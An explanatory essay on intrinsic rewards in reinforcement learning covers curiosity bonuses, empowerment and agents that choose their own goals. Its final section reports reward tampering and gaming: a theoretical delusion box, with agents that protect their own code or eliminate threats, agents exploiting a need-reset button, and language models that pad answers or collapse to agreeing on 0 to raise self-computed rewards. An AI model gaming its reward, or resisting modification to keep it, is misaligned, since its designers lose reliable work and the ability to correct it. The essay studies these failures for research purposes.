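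Progress is hard to measure. Suppose the coin lands heads and the agent moves its predicted probability of heads halfway to 1, from 0.5 to 0.75. Its squared error on that same flip falls from 0.25 to 0.0625, which looks like progress, but the agent has learned nothing about the next flip. If it keeps updating this way, it will be rewarded for false progress for as long as it watches. Comparing average errors over many flips would avoid this, but would take more computation and delay the reward. An agent may also give up too early on a subject where its predictions improve only after long practice.

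Information gain measures learning by the change in the agent's beliefs, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them:

information gain = Σ new probability × log₂(new probability / old probability)

Suppose the forager thinks the bush is equally likely to be in any of the four corners. If it looks in one and finds the bush, it gains log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information. If it finds nothing, the probability for each remaining corner rises from 1/4 to 1/3, and it gains log₂(4/3), or about 0.4 bits. A second look at the same corner gives it no new information. Barto and colleagues use the same idea to explain why television snow is boring. Any particular frame of snow is extremely improbable, but a viewer who already expects random frames doesn't revise any beliefs.

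This protection depends on what the beliefs are about. In an example from Belikov, an agent has beliefs about the current state of the world, including which face of a die is up. Each throw has six equally likely outcomes, so seeing the result yields log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, and the agent can keep gaining information by throwing the die forever. If its beliefs were only about whether the die was fair, it would soon stop learning from the throws.

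Another weakness of information gain as a bonus is that it shrinks too quickly. Bellemare and colleagues proved that the gain from a single observation is at most 1/N, where N is the pseudo-count. When N is 100, the gain is at most 0.01, while a count bonus of 1/√N is still 0.1. Zico Kolter and Andrew Ng had shown in 2009 that a bonus that shrinks as fast as 1/N cannot guarantee near-optimal behaviour, because the agent may stop exploring too soon. An agent that plans for the total information it will gain in future avoids this problem, but even the gain from one observation is usually impractical to calculate for a large model.

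### Random network distillation

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, kept prediction error but changed what the agent predicts. They used two neural networks. The target network has random weights that never change, and it turns each screen x into a list of numbers f(x). The predictor network g learns to produce the same numbers for the screens the agent visits. The bonus is

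‖g(x) − f(x)‖².

Suppose the target gives (0.8, −0.3) for some screen and the predictor gives (0.2, 0.1). The bonus is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. After some training on similar screens, the predictor gives (0.7, −0.2), and the bonus is 0.02. The outputs have no meaning of their own, but the error between them is a useful sign of novelty because a network usually makes smaller errors on inputs that resemble its training data.

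Although this bonus is a prediction error, it is closer to novelty than to surprise by Barto and colleagues' definitions, because it depends on whether the agent has seen similar screens, not on whether it expected this one. If a television has a hundred channels, the bonus shrinks once the predictor has learned the hundred pictures, even if the next channel is still impossible to guess. Pure static is harder to learn because every frame is new, so the bonus falls only as far as the predictor can generalize.

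A predictor that learned perfectly could copy the target network exactly, and then even unvisited places would earn no bonus. Burda and colleagues tested for this with images of handwritten digits and found that ordinary training didn't generalize that well. The predictor still made larger errors on digits it had rarely seen.

### Montezuma's Revenge

For several years, researchers judged exploration bonuses largely by one Atari game, Montezuma's Revenge. The player explores rooms full of traps, keys and locked doors, and rewards can be hundreds of steps apart. In 2016 most published agents still scored close to zero. Bellemare and colleagues' agent, with its pseudo-count bonus, learned to get through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms, and one run consistently scored 6,600.

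*Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018) reported a higher score than earlier methods by starting practice games from points in a recorded human game. That avoids much of the exploration problem, because a person has already found the way. Random network distillation didn't need a demonstration. Burda and colleagues compared its average scores with those of agents that had no bonus or a bonus for errors in predicting the next screen:

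| Game | No bonus | Next-screen prediction error | Random network distillation | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 2,497 | 400 | 8,152 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 0 | 1,712 | 1,859 | 1,188 |
| Gravitar | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,906 | 3,351 |
| Private Eye | 105 | 33 | 8,666 | 69,571 |
| Solaris | 3,387 | 3,246 | 3,282 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | 0 | 0 | −3 | 6,464 |

In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent with the ordinary prediction bonus ran into a version of the noisy-television problem. The experimenters had the game sometimes repeat the previous action at random, to stop agents from memorizing a sequence of moves. The agent went back and forth between two rooms because it couldn't predict whether one more step at the boundary would take it across.

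Agents trained only on the random network distillation bonus, without the score, still found more than half the rooms, and one run found 21. For these agents, Burda and colleagues let the sum of future bonuses continue past "game over". Otherwise, an agent attempting a dangerous jump to a new room would count death as the loss of all future discoveries, when it would really only have to replay from the start. Burda and colleagues didn't do the same for the score, because an agent might then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat.

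The best agents often found 22 rooms but seldom finished the level. The level has six doors and four single-use keys, and the last room is behind two of the doors. The player therefore has to leave two easier doors locked, although opening them would earn points immediately. The bonus encourages an agent to find out what a nearby object does but gives it too little reason to save keys for much later. Once the agents had collected all the points they could reliably get, they often started jumping back and forth over a moving skull. Burda and colleagues suggest that such moments stayed novel because they are hard to reach and survive.

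In 2019 Adrien Ecoffet and colleagues averaged more than 43,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge with Go-Explore, which kept an archive of promising situations and returned to them before exploring further. It returned to them by reloading saved game states, which isn't possible in most real tasks. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual Atari set. It trained policies with different bonus weights and learned which to use at each stage. Researchers have since used Montezuma's Revenge to study other problems. *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024), for example, uses it with random network distillation to study how agents lose old skills during further training.

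### Exploring to build a model

A score in one game doesn't show whether the agent learned anything useful for other tasks. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by letting agents explore with 24 different intrinsic rewards. They used the resulting experience to train world models, which are networks that predict what follows from an agent's actions. They then had each agent practise tasks inside its model before testing the agent in the real environment.

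The rewards came from three families. Curiosity rewards depend on prediction error, uncertainty or learning progress. Entropy rewards encourage an agent to spread its visits over many states. Competence rewards encourage reliable control over outcomes. One example is empowerment, which measures how much an agent's actions can affect its future.

In 25 simulated movement tasks where agents sensed their own joints, many of the rewards produced agents that performed as well as those trained on the task itself. In Craftax, a game about gathering materials and making tools, the best reward produced only 51 per cent of that level of performance. Curiosity rewards were the strongest family overall, and competence rewards did badly when agents had to learn from images. But the best method varied with the environment and the kind of world model. Extra complexity often didn't help. Across nine settings,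 plain prediction error improved performance by 17.7 per cent on average, while the 2017 method of predicting only what the agent can affect improved it by 12.8 per cent. An entropy method called Proto-RL improved it by 25.8 per cent, more than any curiosity method Keller and colleagues discuss in that comparison.

The best reward in Craftax was Never Give Up, which DeepMind introduced in 2020. It multiplies novelty within the current episode by novelty over the agent's whole life, which it measures with random network distillation. After 500,000 steps of practice on the task, agents that started with a world model built from this reward's exploration scored 15.8, while agents that started from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up. But the exploration had taken 5 million steps, so the method saves experience overall only if the same model is useful for several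 tasks.

Belikov's review explains why no single reward is likely to work best in every environment. An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching noise, while one rewarded for control can get stuck flipping a switch with many settings. Novelty rewards can fail when a program rescales them within each batch of experience. A batch of three episodes that visit 10, 11 and 12 cells then earns the same rewards as a batch that visits 100, 110 and 120, so the agent may get no signal that it is exploring less.

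Belikov proposes combining rewards that fail in different ways. For example, an agent might earn reward by changing the pixels of a picture. If one half of the picture has to help predict the other, random noise earns nothing. If the pictures also have to vary, the agent can't draw the same checkerboard every time. It could still cycle through a few dull patterns, and Belikov doubts that changing the agent alone will solve the problem. He suggests giving agents limited energy, so that they have to leave an absorbing toy to find food, but he hasn't yet run the experiment.

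### Curiosity in language models

Language models trained by trial and error can also explore too little. In a common kind of training, a model writes many solutions to a maths problem and gets a reward when the final answer is correct. It can settle early on one style of solution and stop trying others. In 2025 Runpeng Dai and colleagues added two curiosity bonuses to this training. One was for solutions with high perplexity, meaning that the model had given their wording a low probability. The other was for disagreement among several estimates of how well a solution would turn out. Together, the bonuses raised scores on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination by about three percentage points.

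Perplexity measures surprise, so a perplexity bonus has a version of the noisy television problem. A model can always earn the bonus by writing improbable nonsense. The reward for correct answers limits this, but only while it outweighs the bonus.

### When nothing is new

Most of these bonuses aren't Markov rewards, because they depend on the agent's history as well as its current state and action. The forager gets 0.1 for its first visit to a cell and 0.01 for its hundredth. Adding the visit counts to the state would make the bonus Markov, just as adding hunger did for the eating reward. But with counts from 0 to 100 for each of the nine cells, there are 101⁹ combinations, or about 10¹⁸. With random network distillation, the state would have to include every weight of the predictor network.

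In practice, agents don't observe these quantities. Lintunen (2025) notes in *VendiRL* that this makes the problem partially observable, since the same move can earn a different reward after each update to the network. The value function then has to track a reward that keeps changing. Burda and colleagues make this easier by learning separate value functions for the score and the bonus and by continually rescaling the bonus as it shrinks.

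A shrinking bonus makes sense if its purpose is to help the agent maximize its task reward. Suppose the forager can visit one of two bushes on each trip. It knows one is worth 1, and the other, which it hasn't tried, is worth 0.95. With a count bonus of 0.1/√N, the first three visits to the poorer bush are worth about 1.05, 1.02 and 1.01. The fourth is worth 1.00, no more than a visit to the better bush, so the forager stops visiting the poorer one. On this view, once the agent has learned its environment, it should behave as if the bonus had never existed, and any bonus that remains is a flaw. Nguyen and Nguyen add that a fixed weight can waste effort even earlier, because it gives two equally novel places the same bonus even when only one leads to task reward.

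The other view is that exploring is one of the agent's lasting goals. Such an agent might still give up task reward for something new after it has mastered the task. If everything within reach is familiar, it should look for a way out, and if there isn't one, its curiosity gives it no reason to prefer any action. The agents that played Montezuma's Revenge without the score behaved somewhat like this. They collected points while the keys and other objects were new, then lost interest in them. We should expect this of an agent whose only goal was to explore, though it is a failure if the bonus was supposed to raise the score.

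Prediction error fits neither view in a random world, since it keeps rewarding an agent that has nothing left to learn. A bonus for places the agent hasn't visited lately, like the one in the foraging experiments, also never fades. It would keep sending the forager back to the poorer bush, and the forager would lose 0.05 berries each time. These visits are wasted if the bushes never change, but the forager has to keep checking if the poorer bush might one day become the better one.

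## Agents that choose their own goals

The exploration bonuses described so far depend on what an agent has seen or can predict. Other intrinsic rewards depend on what the agent can do, which is closer to White's idea that animals play to become competent. Some researchers let the agent choose its own goals, and therefore which reward to learn from.

### Keeping options open

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, suggest that people value being prepared because it is a rough guide to how well they will do later. Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv had proposed a measure of preparedness in 2005, which they called empowerment. It is the most information that an agent's next few actions could carry about what it will sense afterwards. If A is the sequence of actions and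 S′ is what the agent senses at the end, then

empowerment = max [H(S′) − H(S′ | A)].

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the uncertainty about the result when the agent's actions are unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when they are known. "Max" means that we choose the probabilities of the action sequences to make the difference as large as possible. Engineers use the same formula to calculate the capacity of a communication channel.

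If each action has only one possible result, the second term is 0, and empowerment is the logarithm of the number of results the agent can tell apart. Suppose an agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. After one action, it could be in any of two cells if it started at the end of a corridor, or any of five if it started in the middle of a large room.

| Position | One action | Two actions |
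|---|---|---|
| End of a corridor | log₂ 2 = 1 bit | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 bits |
| Middle of a large room | log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits | log₂ 13 ≈ 3.7 bits |

Randomness doesn't count as control. If two buttons each light a lamp at random half the time, the lamp carries no information about which button the agent pressed, so the buttons add nothing to the agent's empowerment. The agent also has to be able to sense its effects. In one of Klyubin's simulations, an agent that could push a box had higher empowerment near the box when it could see the box, but the same empowerment everywhere when it couldn't.

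The empowerment formula contains no goal. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that the maximization scores a state and doesn't predict what the agent will do there. An agent rewarded for empowerment would walk to the middle of the room and could then stand still. Keller made a similar point in a talk that Hadi (2026) summarizes in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents (Reece Keller)*. He thinks curiosity is better for exploring, because empowerment settles on one state of maximum control, but he considers empowerment a more natural guide to learning what one can control.

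Empowerment also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If we ignore the bush, the forager can get from any cell of its grid to any other in four moves. Its four-move empowerment is therefore log₂ 9, or about 3.2 bits, in every cell, so empowerment gives it no reason to prefer one cell to another. Salge and colleagues call this the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", because an agent that can do everything from anywhere has no reason to do anything in particular. They also acknowledge that an agent seeking empowerment won't pursue a goal in a place with few options, such as a berry at the end of a corridor.

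Empowerment measures only how much an agent's actions influence its observations. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) define plasticity as the influence of an agent's observations on its actions. They prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that an agent's own plasticity and empowerment can be in tension. An agent that chooses its goals based on experience needs both plasticity and empowerment.

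### Practising skills

The playroom agent that Singh and colleagues built in 2004 starts learning a new skill the first time it causes a particular change in light or sound, and it updates all its skills simultaneously as it moves around. Each skill consists of a policy, a set of states in which the agent can start it, and a condition for stopping. The agent also learns to predict the probability P that the skill will produce its change from each state. When the change happens, the agent receives a reward for surprise proportional to 1 − P.

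This reward affects only what the agent chooses to do next. The agent learns each skill from a separate measure of success, which is whether the intended event happened. It can therefore still turn on the light after doing so has come to earn little of this reward, and it keeps doing so because it needs the light to find the block that starts the music. In the experiment, the agent learned the simple skills first, then combined them to learn the complex ones fairly quickly. When the only external reward was for making the toy monkey cry out, agents that also had intrinsic rewards learned the task much faster than agents without them.

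The playroom agent chooses when to practise each skill, but the skills are limited to events its designers selected. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas et al., 2022) reviews agents that generate their own goals. Such an agent has to learn how to represent goals compactly and how to tell whether it has achieved them. Programmers often make the goal an extra input to the reward function. For example, the forager's goal g could be any of the nine cells, with a reward of 1 for arriving there. A single policy could then take the current cell and the goal as inputs.

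Lintunen's agent picks one of its goals at random, practises it for a while, then picks again. Its reward is the effective number of different skills it has. By this measure, eight untrained skills counted as 2.6, while eight skills that another method had trained to be easy to tell apart counted as 7.6. The user has to define "different", however. With one definition, the agent's skills headed in different directions from the centre, and with another, they differed in how widely they spread out.

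### A reward for choosing goals

An agent that draws its goals at random wastes practice on goals that are impossible or already mastered. Gershman proposes a second level of decision-making to choose goals. The lower level is an ordinary task with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal g and 0 otherwise. At the upper level, the agent's action is to choose g, and the state includes the current goal and any facts about the agent that affect the choice. He calls the upper level's value function a subjective function because it depends on features of the agent.

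If the upper level simply maximized the lower level's value, the agent would keep choosing the nearest goal it could reach. Gershman replaces reward with prediction error, the correction that drives ordinary value learning. Let s₀ be the starting state, sₜ the state after t moves and Rₜ the reward for the t-th move. V̂ is the agent's current estimate of value for the chosen goal. The prediction error for the t-th move is

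δₜ = Rₜ + γV̂(sₜ) − V̂(sₜ₋₁).

Expected prediction error, U, is the average discounted sum of these errors, δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ + … For the first three moves, the sum is

δ₁ + γδ₂ + γ²δ₃ = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + γ³V̂(s₃) − V̂(s₀).

The estimates for s₁ and s₂ have cancelled, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. With more moves, the term containing the last estimate shrinks towards 0, and the rewards add up to the return. On average, the return is the true value V of the agent's policy, so

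U = V − V̂.

The derivation requires V̂ to stay fixed, or nearly so, while the errors add up. Suppose the forager is in the south-west corner, γ is 0.9, and an attempt ends when it reaches its goal:

| Goal | V | V̂ | U |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbouring cell, already mastered | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| North-east corner, still underestimated | 0.729 | 0.2 | 0.529 |
| A cell behind a wall, known to be unreachable | 0 | 0 | 0 |

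An agent that maximized V would choose the neighbouring cell every time, while one that maximizes U chooses the north-east corner. As the agent practises reaching that corner, V̂ for the corner rises to 0.729 and U falls to 0, so the agent no longer has a reason to choose it. The agent also has no lasting reason to choose a goal that depends on a coin toss, because the good and bad surprises cancel out.

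The algebra is the same as for potential-based shaping, with V̂ as the potential. For a given goal, an agent therefore takes the same route whether it maximizes U or V, and the choice between them affects only which goal it prefers.

The agent doesn't know V, however, and if it did, it could correct V̂ immediately. To choose by U, it has to predict that it will do better than its own estimate. That prediction requires knowledge that the equations don't supply, such as a record of how quickly the agent has improved at similar goals.

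### Five criteria

Gershman gives five criteria for a good subjective function:

- It should lead the agent to cover many goals, without cycling among a few.
- It should favour goals the agent can achieve now, and move on once it has achieved them.
- It should reuse calculations the agent already makes.
- It should be hard to satisfy by self-deception, such as by deciding that everything is rewarding.
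- It should not depend much on debatable choices about what to include in the state, such as hunger.

Expected prediction error does well on the first two because mastered and impossible goals both score about 0. It meets the third because value learning already computes prediction errors. On the fourth, Gershman argues that if everything were rewarding, the agent would come to expect reward and the errors would vanish. An agent that deliberately learned slowly to keep the errors large would earn less value.

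He asserts that it meets the fifth criterion but doesn't explain why, and the forager example suggests otherwise. Goals in the model are states, so adding hunger to the state turns nine goals into eighteen, and adding the hour of the day makes 432. The forager would then take far longer to run out of goals, even though the grid would be the same.

Gershman also considers a mixture, αV + (1 − α)U, which equals V − (1 − α)V̂. It gives the agent some reason to return to valuable goals it has mastered, but when it returns depends strongly on α. In the example above, the agent goes back to the neighbouring cell once V̂ for the far corner passes 0.46 if α is 0.5, but keeps practising until V̂ reaches 0.70 if α is 0.1. He says new simulations should determine which settings work well.

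### Do people choose goals this way?

Some of the evidence Gershman cites is about how pleasure fades with familiarity. In a 2014 gambling experiment by Robb Rutledge and colleagues, people's recent prediction errors strongly predicted how happy they said they were from moment to moment. This suggests that people enjoy doing better than expected, but not that they choose goals for that reason.

People also tend to prefer rising payments to falling ones, even when the rising payments add up to less. Gershman thinks expected prediction error explains this, because before an agent reaches its goal, each error roughly tracks how fast the estimated value is rising. But with γ at 0.9, payments of 1, 2 and 3 have a discounted value of 5.23, while payments of 3, 2 and 1 have a value of 5.61. By his own identity, U is then higher for the falling payments if V̂ is the same for both. The theory predicts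 a preference for rising payments only if people underestimate their value by more than they underestimate the value of falling ones.

Other studies look at when people and animals seek or avoid information. People at risk of Huntington's disease tend to underestimate their risk and avoid genetic testing. If their estimates are too optimistic, they should expect bad surprises, so avoiding the test fits the theory. Pigeons can show the opposite preference. In a 1974 experiment by S. B. Kendall, they could choose guaranteed food or a gamble that gave food half the time. They preferred the gamble when coloured lights signalled in advance whether food was coming, but not when the lights were uninformative.

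Gershman explains the pigeons' choice by supposing that their estimates are too pessimistic. A long delay between light and food makes the food's value harder to judge, which can pull the estimate down towards a low prior expectation. Consistent with this, pigeons make the choice mainly when the delay is long. This gives Gershman an independent reason to assume pessimism. If he could assume optimism or pessimism as needed, the theory would be hard to refute.

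The studies of play bear most directly on how people choose goals. In one, a box of stickers lay at the end of a spiral marked on the floor. All the children told to fetch the stickers walked straight to the box, while most of those invited to play followed the spiral. Adults also pursue arbitrary goals efficiently. Bruce Masters, for example, held the record for visiting the most pubs, with 46,495. These cases show that people adopt goals with no obvious practical use, but many theories of goal choice could explain this. Gershman acknowledges that experiments have yet to establish whether his theory can predict people's choices quantitatively.

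### The reward above the goals

Gershman grants that we can rewrite any agent of this kind as an ordinary one with a larger state. The rewritten agent's state includes its position, current goal and value estimates. Its actions include choosing a goal, and its reward is the prediction error. The agent didn't choose the formula for that reward and can't change it by choosing a new goal, so a fixed reward function still drives its behavior.

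The rewritten agent would be far harder to train because its state would have to include all of the forager's value estimates. With nine cells and nine goals, the forager has 81 estimates. If each could take ten values, there would be 10⁸¹ possible combinations. An agent with two levels picks a goal and then deals with only nine cells. This is a good reason to build agents with two levels, but the top level's reward is still fixed.

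Even an agent that chooses its own goals seems to need a fixed starting point. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (2026) argues that if each goal needed a further goal to explain it, the explanation would never end. It proposes a single permanent objective, such as keeping open the widest variety of future actions and states. Under this objective, thirst matters because an animal that dies of thirst has no more options, and choosing a well is a temporary goal that serves the objective. In a discussion that Hadi (2026) reports in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning (David Abel)*, Thomas Ringstrom suggested that empowerment could play a similar role by giving an agent a reason to have preferences at all. De Font-Reaulx also proposes one target that never changes, but in his theory the agent has to infer what it is.

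If the top-level reward is fixed, we can ask where it came from, as we did with the reward for eating. A designer or evolution could try many subjective reward functions and keep the one whose agents had the highest fitness. Gershman appeals to fitness when he notes that an animal that enjoyed falling off cliffs wouldn't live long. But his criterion of covering many goals is closer to a designer's objective. He adopts it because researchers think general intelligence requires breadth, and he accepts that a specialist might do well in its own niche.

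Choosing goals by expected prediction error alone would probably not maximise fitness. A forager has to eat repeatedly, but once it has mastered the route to the bush, U is 0 and it has no reason to go back. Giving some weight to value doesn't solve this, because every goal is worth 1, so a fully trained forager would prefer whichever cell was nearest. Food has to be worth more than an ordinary cell, at least when the forager is hungry. Gershman's framework allows other reward functions at the lower level, but expected prediction error doesn't determine how much food should be worth, so the animal still needs something like a built-in drive.

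A weaker version of his claim still holds. Making new objectives can be part of an agent's intelligence even if a fixed reward explains why it makes them, just as remembering where the nuts are is part of a squirrel's intelligence even if hunger explains why it remembers. The fixed formula also doesn't determine the agent's goals by itself. Two foragers with the same α but different experience can want different things, and each will want something else after more practice.

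But his model explains how agents choose goals better than how they create them, because the modeller specifies the possible goals in advance as a set of states. In 2016, 4,000 people set a world record by forming a giant DNA helix on a beach in Bulgaria. Expected prediction error might help explain why people would find such a goal attractive and why they might not care to repeat it, but it doesn't explain how someone came up with the idea.

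## When an agent can satisfy or alter its own reward

An agent that chooses its own goals still can't choose its top-level reward, provided it can't reach the machinery that computes it. Sutton and Barto build this condition into their definition of the environment, but it may not hold in the real world. A forager that found a way to stimulate its own critic could get a reward of 1 at every step without eating, and its learning rule would strongly reinforce this behavior. Researchers often call this wireheading, after experiments like the one in which Olds's rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

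### Changing the reward function or its inputs

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two kinds of tampering. In reward function tampering, the agent changes the rule that turns information into reward, or interferes with the feedback that people use to correct the rule. An example is a forager that rewires its critic to give a reward of 1 for standing in the south-west corner. In input tampering, the agent leaves the rule alone but feeds it false information about the world, as when a self-driving car exploits a bug in its GPS receiver to appear to be at its destination. Neither term covers an agent that simply exploits a badly chosen reward, like the hungry-thirsty agent that stayed at the water and drank indefinitely.

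Their running example is a grid on which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area, and the designer wants only diamonds there. The reward for each rock and each diamond is either 1 or −1, and the agent can flip either setting by standing on a particular cell. The initial settings wrongly reward rocks, but a user corrects them if the agent passes by. An agent that maximizes its total reward sets both to 1 and pushes both rocks and diamonds into the goal area. With one of each there, it gets 2 per step, whereas the user's settings would give it 0.

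Flipping a setting is tampering only because the designer regards those cells as the reward function and assumed the agent would leave them alone, not because of anything in the grid itself.

### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked what ideal learners would do if they could control everything they observe. Their delusion box sits between the agent and the world and runs any program the agent gives it, so the agent can replace its real observations with any others. The agents are theoretical: they have unlimited computing power and consider every computable world that fits their experience.

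An agent that seeks reward will program the box to show it the maximum reward, 1, at every step. Suppose it gives probability P to the box being real, and expects an average reward of r̄ if the box is real but it doesn't use it. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Ignoring it is worth at most

P × r̄ + (1 − P) × 1,

even if we generously assume a perfect reward whenever there is no box. Using the box is therefore better once P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). If r̄ is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure that the box exists. If r̄ is 0.9, it will do so by the time it is about 91 per cent sure.

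An agent whose goal is to see certain observations will also use the box if faking them takes fewer steps than bringing them about. So will an agent that wants to predict its observations correctly, because it can program a sequence that never surprises it. But an agent that seeks knowledge, by trying to rule out as many possible worlds as it can, has no reason to keep using the box, because it learns nothing from observations it wrote itself. This agent is safe from delusion but may not be useful to its designer. For example, it might study berries when the designer wanted it to collect them.

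Ring and Orseau then let the world read and rewrite the agent's code, which makes the agent mortal. A reward seeker with a delusion box already has the maximum reward, so it can lose only the ability to keep receiving it. They argue that, under some simplifying assumptions, its best behaviour is the same as that of an agent whose only goal is to keep its code intact. A wireheaded agent might therefore actively protect itself. The agents that fake their observations have a harder choice, because using the box blinds them to danger. They might first look for a safe state, which they could reach by hiding, negotiating or eliminating threats.

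### A button that resets every need

In this theory, tampering earns more reward than anything else, so one might try to limit how much reward it can yield. A reward for reducing needs is limited in this way, because an agent can't relieve more need than it has. Metoyer (2026) tested whether the limit protects an ordinary learning agent in *Satisfied, Not Solving*.

The agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal on a small grid. Reaching the goal earned up to 1. The agent had three needs: new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need started at 0.5 and grew slowly until the agent did something to relieve it. The drive was the sum of the squared needs, so it started at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75. At each step, the agent's extra reward was the fall in the drive. As with potential-based shaping, the intermediate terms cancel, so the total extra reward in one attempt is the starting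 drive minus the final drive, which can't exceed 0.75.

Metoyer then gave the agents a button that reset all three needs to zero. The best policy would press it once or twice and still go to the goal, earning a total of at least 1.46 in every layout checked. Only 2 of 80 agents with the button learned the task, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In replays, agents with the button typically collected at least 93 per cent of the possible reward for relieving needs and almost nothing for the task, for a total of about 0.7.

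The trained agents' behaviour was close to random, so it isn't quite accurate to say they became addicted to the button. They pressed it on between 6 and 27 per cent of steps, depending on the settings, while an agent choosing at random among its seven actions would press it on 14 per cent. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that random pressing already keeps the needs low, and that the frequent rewards for relief then drown out the rare reward for reaching the goal. A penalty of 0.01 per press barely helped, with 3 of 20 agents solving the task. With a penalty of 0.1, all 20 solved it.

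Metoyer had designed that reward by hand. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, which reported a second experiment in November 2026, tested whether a reward chosen for its results would hold up better. Each candidate reward had four needs, relieved by seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing something. Each need had a weight, an amount of relief per event and a rate of refilling, for twelve numbers in all. One search drew 120 candidates at random, and the other tried 120 concentrated in the region where earlier candidates had done well. Together the searches took 1,560 training runs of about two million steps each, on two tasks involving a key and a door.

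Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with each reward on each task, including a harder task that the search had never used. The score is the agents' success rate averaged over the whole of training, so it rewards learning quickly:

| Reward added to the task reward | Unseen task | First training task | Second training task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.004 | 0.286 | 0.003 |
| Novelty bonus | 0.064 | 0.603 | 0.006 |
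| Best from random search | 0.298 | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| Best from adaptive search | 0.457 | 0.837 | 0.349 |
| Hand-designed needs | 0.768 | 0.903 | 0.073 |

The reward from the adaptive search clearly helped on a task it wasn't selected for. The hand-designed reward did better on that task, but it had the advantage of counting only the events that mattered there, picking up the key and opening the locked door. On the second training task, where it didn't single out the important events, it did much worse than the searched rewards.

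In the reward that the adaptive search selected, the need for picking things up has a weight of 0.632. The first pickup takes this need from 0.5 to 0, which earns 0.632 × 0.5² = 0.16. The first drop earns 0.24 and the first opening 0.10. These three needs never refill, so each gives a reward only once per attempt. The need for new views does refill, and is initially worth 0.14. The four amounts add up to 0.64, which an agent can also get by resetting every need on its first step.

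When Metoyer retrained agents on the first task with a free reset action, they scored 0.136, compared with 0.829 without it. The number that solved the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20. With the reset, the average reward they earned from their needs rose from 0.592 to 0.637 per attempt, but they lost most of the task reward, which was worth up to 1.

None of the agents in the search had a reset action, so a reward that was easy to exploit this way scored as well as one that wasn't, and the search could not select for the safer one. Natural selection had the same limitation with sugar and contraception. Metoyer recommends including such exploits in the environments used for the search, which should help with the ones a designer can anticipate.

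The evidence for transfer comes from one unseen task, where only 4 of the 20 agents with the selected reward were succeeding at least 90 per cent of the time by the end. The test of tampering used one task, one searched reward and a button that agents could press without penalty. All the agents used the same learning algorithm with the same settings, and their near-random behaviour suggests that a setting that discourages randomness might matter. The results don't show that adaptive search is better than random search, since the rewards they selected did about equally well on the tasks used to select them.

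### Language models that reward their own answers

In 2025 several groups tested self-generated reward on a much larger scale, in language models. Rewarding a model for correct answers to maths problems requires someone to supply the answers, so these groups tried rewards that the model could compute from its own output.

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, rewarded a model only for being confident. At each point in its answer, a model gives a probability to every word that could come next. Their method, Intuitor, measures how far these probabilities are from being equal:

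confidence = −(1/n) Σ ln(n × p),

where n is the number of possible words, p is the probability of each, and the reward is the average over the answer. With four possible words at 0.25 each, the confidence is 0. With one at 0.85 and the others at 0.05, it is about 0.90.

A model with three billion parameters solved 54.4 per cent of a set of maths test problems before training, 63.6 per cent after training with correct answers, and 61.2 per cent after training on confidence alone, the method called Intuitor. On a programming test that neither method had trained for, the score rose from 9.3 to 15.3 per cent with Intuitor and fell to 8.5 per cent with correct answers. Another version, which rewarded each answer that matched the most common one among the model's own attempts, did as well on the maths problems as training with correct answers.

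When Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to measure confidence, the model in training learned to add a second, already solved problem to its answer. This raised its reward while its accuracy collapsed. They found no such exploitation when the measure of confidence changed along with the model, but later work suggests that this doesn't solve the problem. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared many rewards based on confidence or agreement, and found that performance rose and then fell with all of them. Zhao and colleagues may have stopped training before performance started to fall.

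*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model whose answers collapsed completely when it was trained on science problems with a reward for agreeing with its own most common answer. When asked how much sucrose a solution needed, it correctly calculated 68.4 grams but gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. It received the full reward because all its attempts agreed.

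A reward for agreement strengthens whichever answer the model already favours. If the model gives one answer 40 per cent of the time and every other answer less often, training pushes the 40 per cent towards 100, whether or not the answer is right. According to He and colleagues, these rewards therefore help when the model's initial confidence is a good guide to correctness. They also found that training on small sets of problems avoided collapse, even when all the model's initial preferences were wrong.

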